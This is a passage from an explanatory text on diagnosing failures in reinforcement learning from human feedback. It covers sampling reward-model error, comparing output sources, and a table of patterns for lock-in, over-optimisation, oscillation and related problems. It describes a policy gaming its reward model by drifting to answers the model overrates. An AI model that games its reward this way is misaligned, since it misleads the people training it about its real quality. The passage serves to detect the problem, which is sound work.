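The third measurement is the reward model's error on fresh behaviour. The sample should be random, since a sample of only high-scoring answers would exaggerate the error. With 400 new comparisons, the estimated error rate is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The developer should test the current policy's output separately from output from another source, such as the base policy. The developer also needs to compare answers between the two sources, because a reward model can rank answers correctly within each source and still score the worse source higher.

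Together, the measurements give a different pattern for each problem. The table shows typical patterns, and real cases may mix them.

| Problem | Separate task measure | Output variety | Error on latest behaviour | Error on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Stays low | Usually low | Often small | Large |
| Over-optimisation | Falls as reward rises | High or low | Large, with scores too high | May be small |
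| Training oscillation | Often swings | May look normal in each snapshot | Often rises after the policy shifts | Changes between rounds |
| Harmless narrowing | High | Low | Small | May be large |
| Too much randomness | Falls or stalls | High, including nonsense | May be small | May be small |

Lock-in is the easiest of these to miss. In the two-action example, a test on the latest behaviour alone would have found no error. Such a test can reveal over-optimisation, because the policy has moved to answers that the reward model overrates. To detect oscillation, the developer has to repeat all of these measurements over several rounds.
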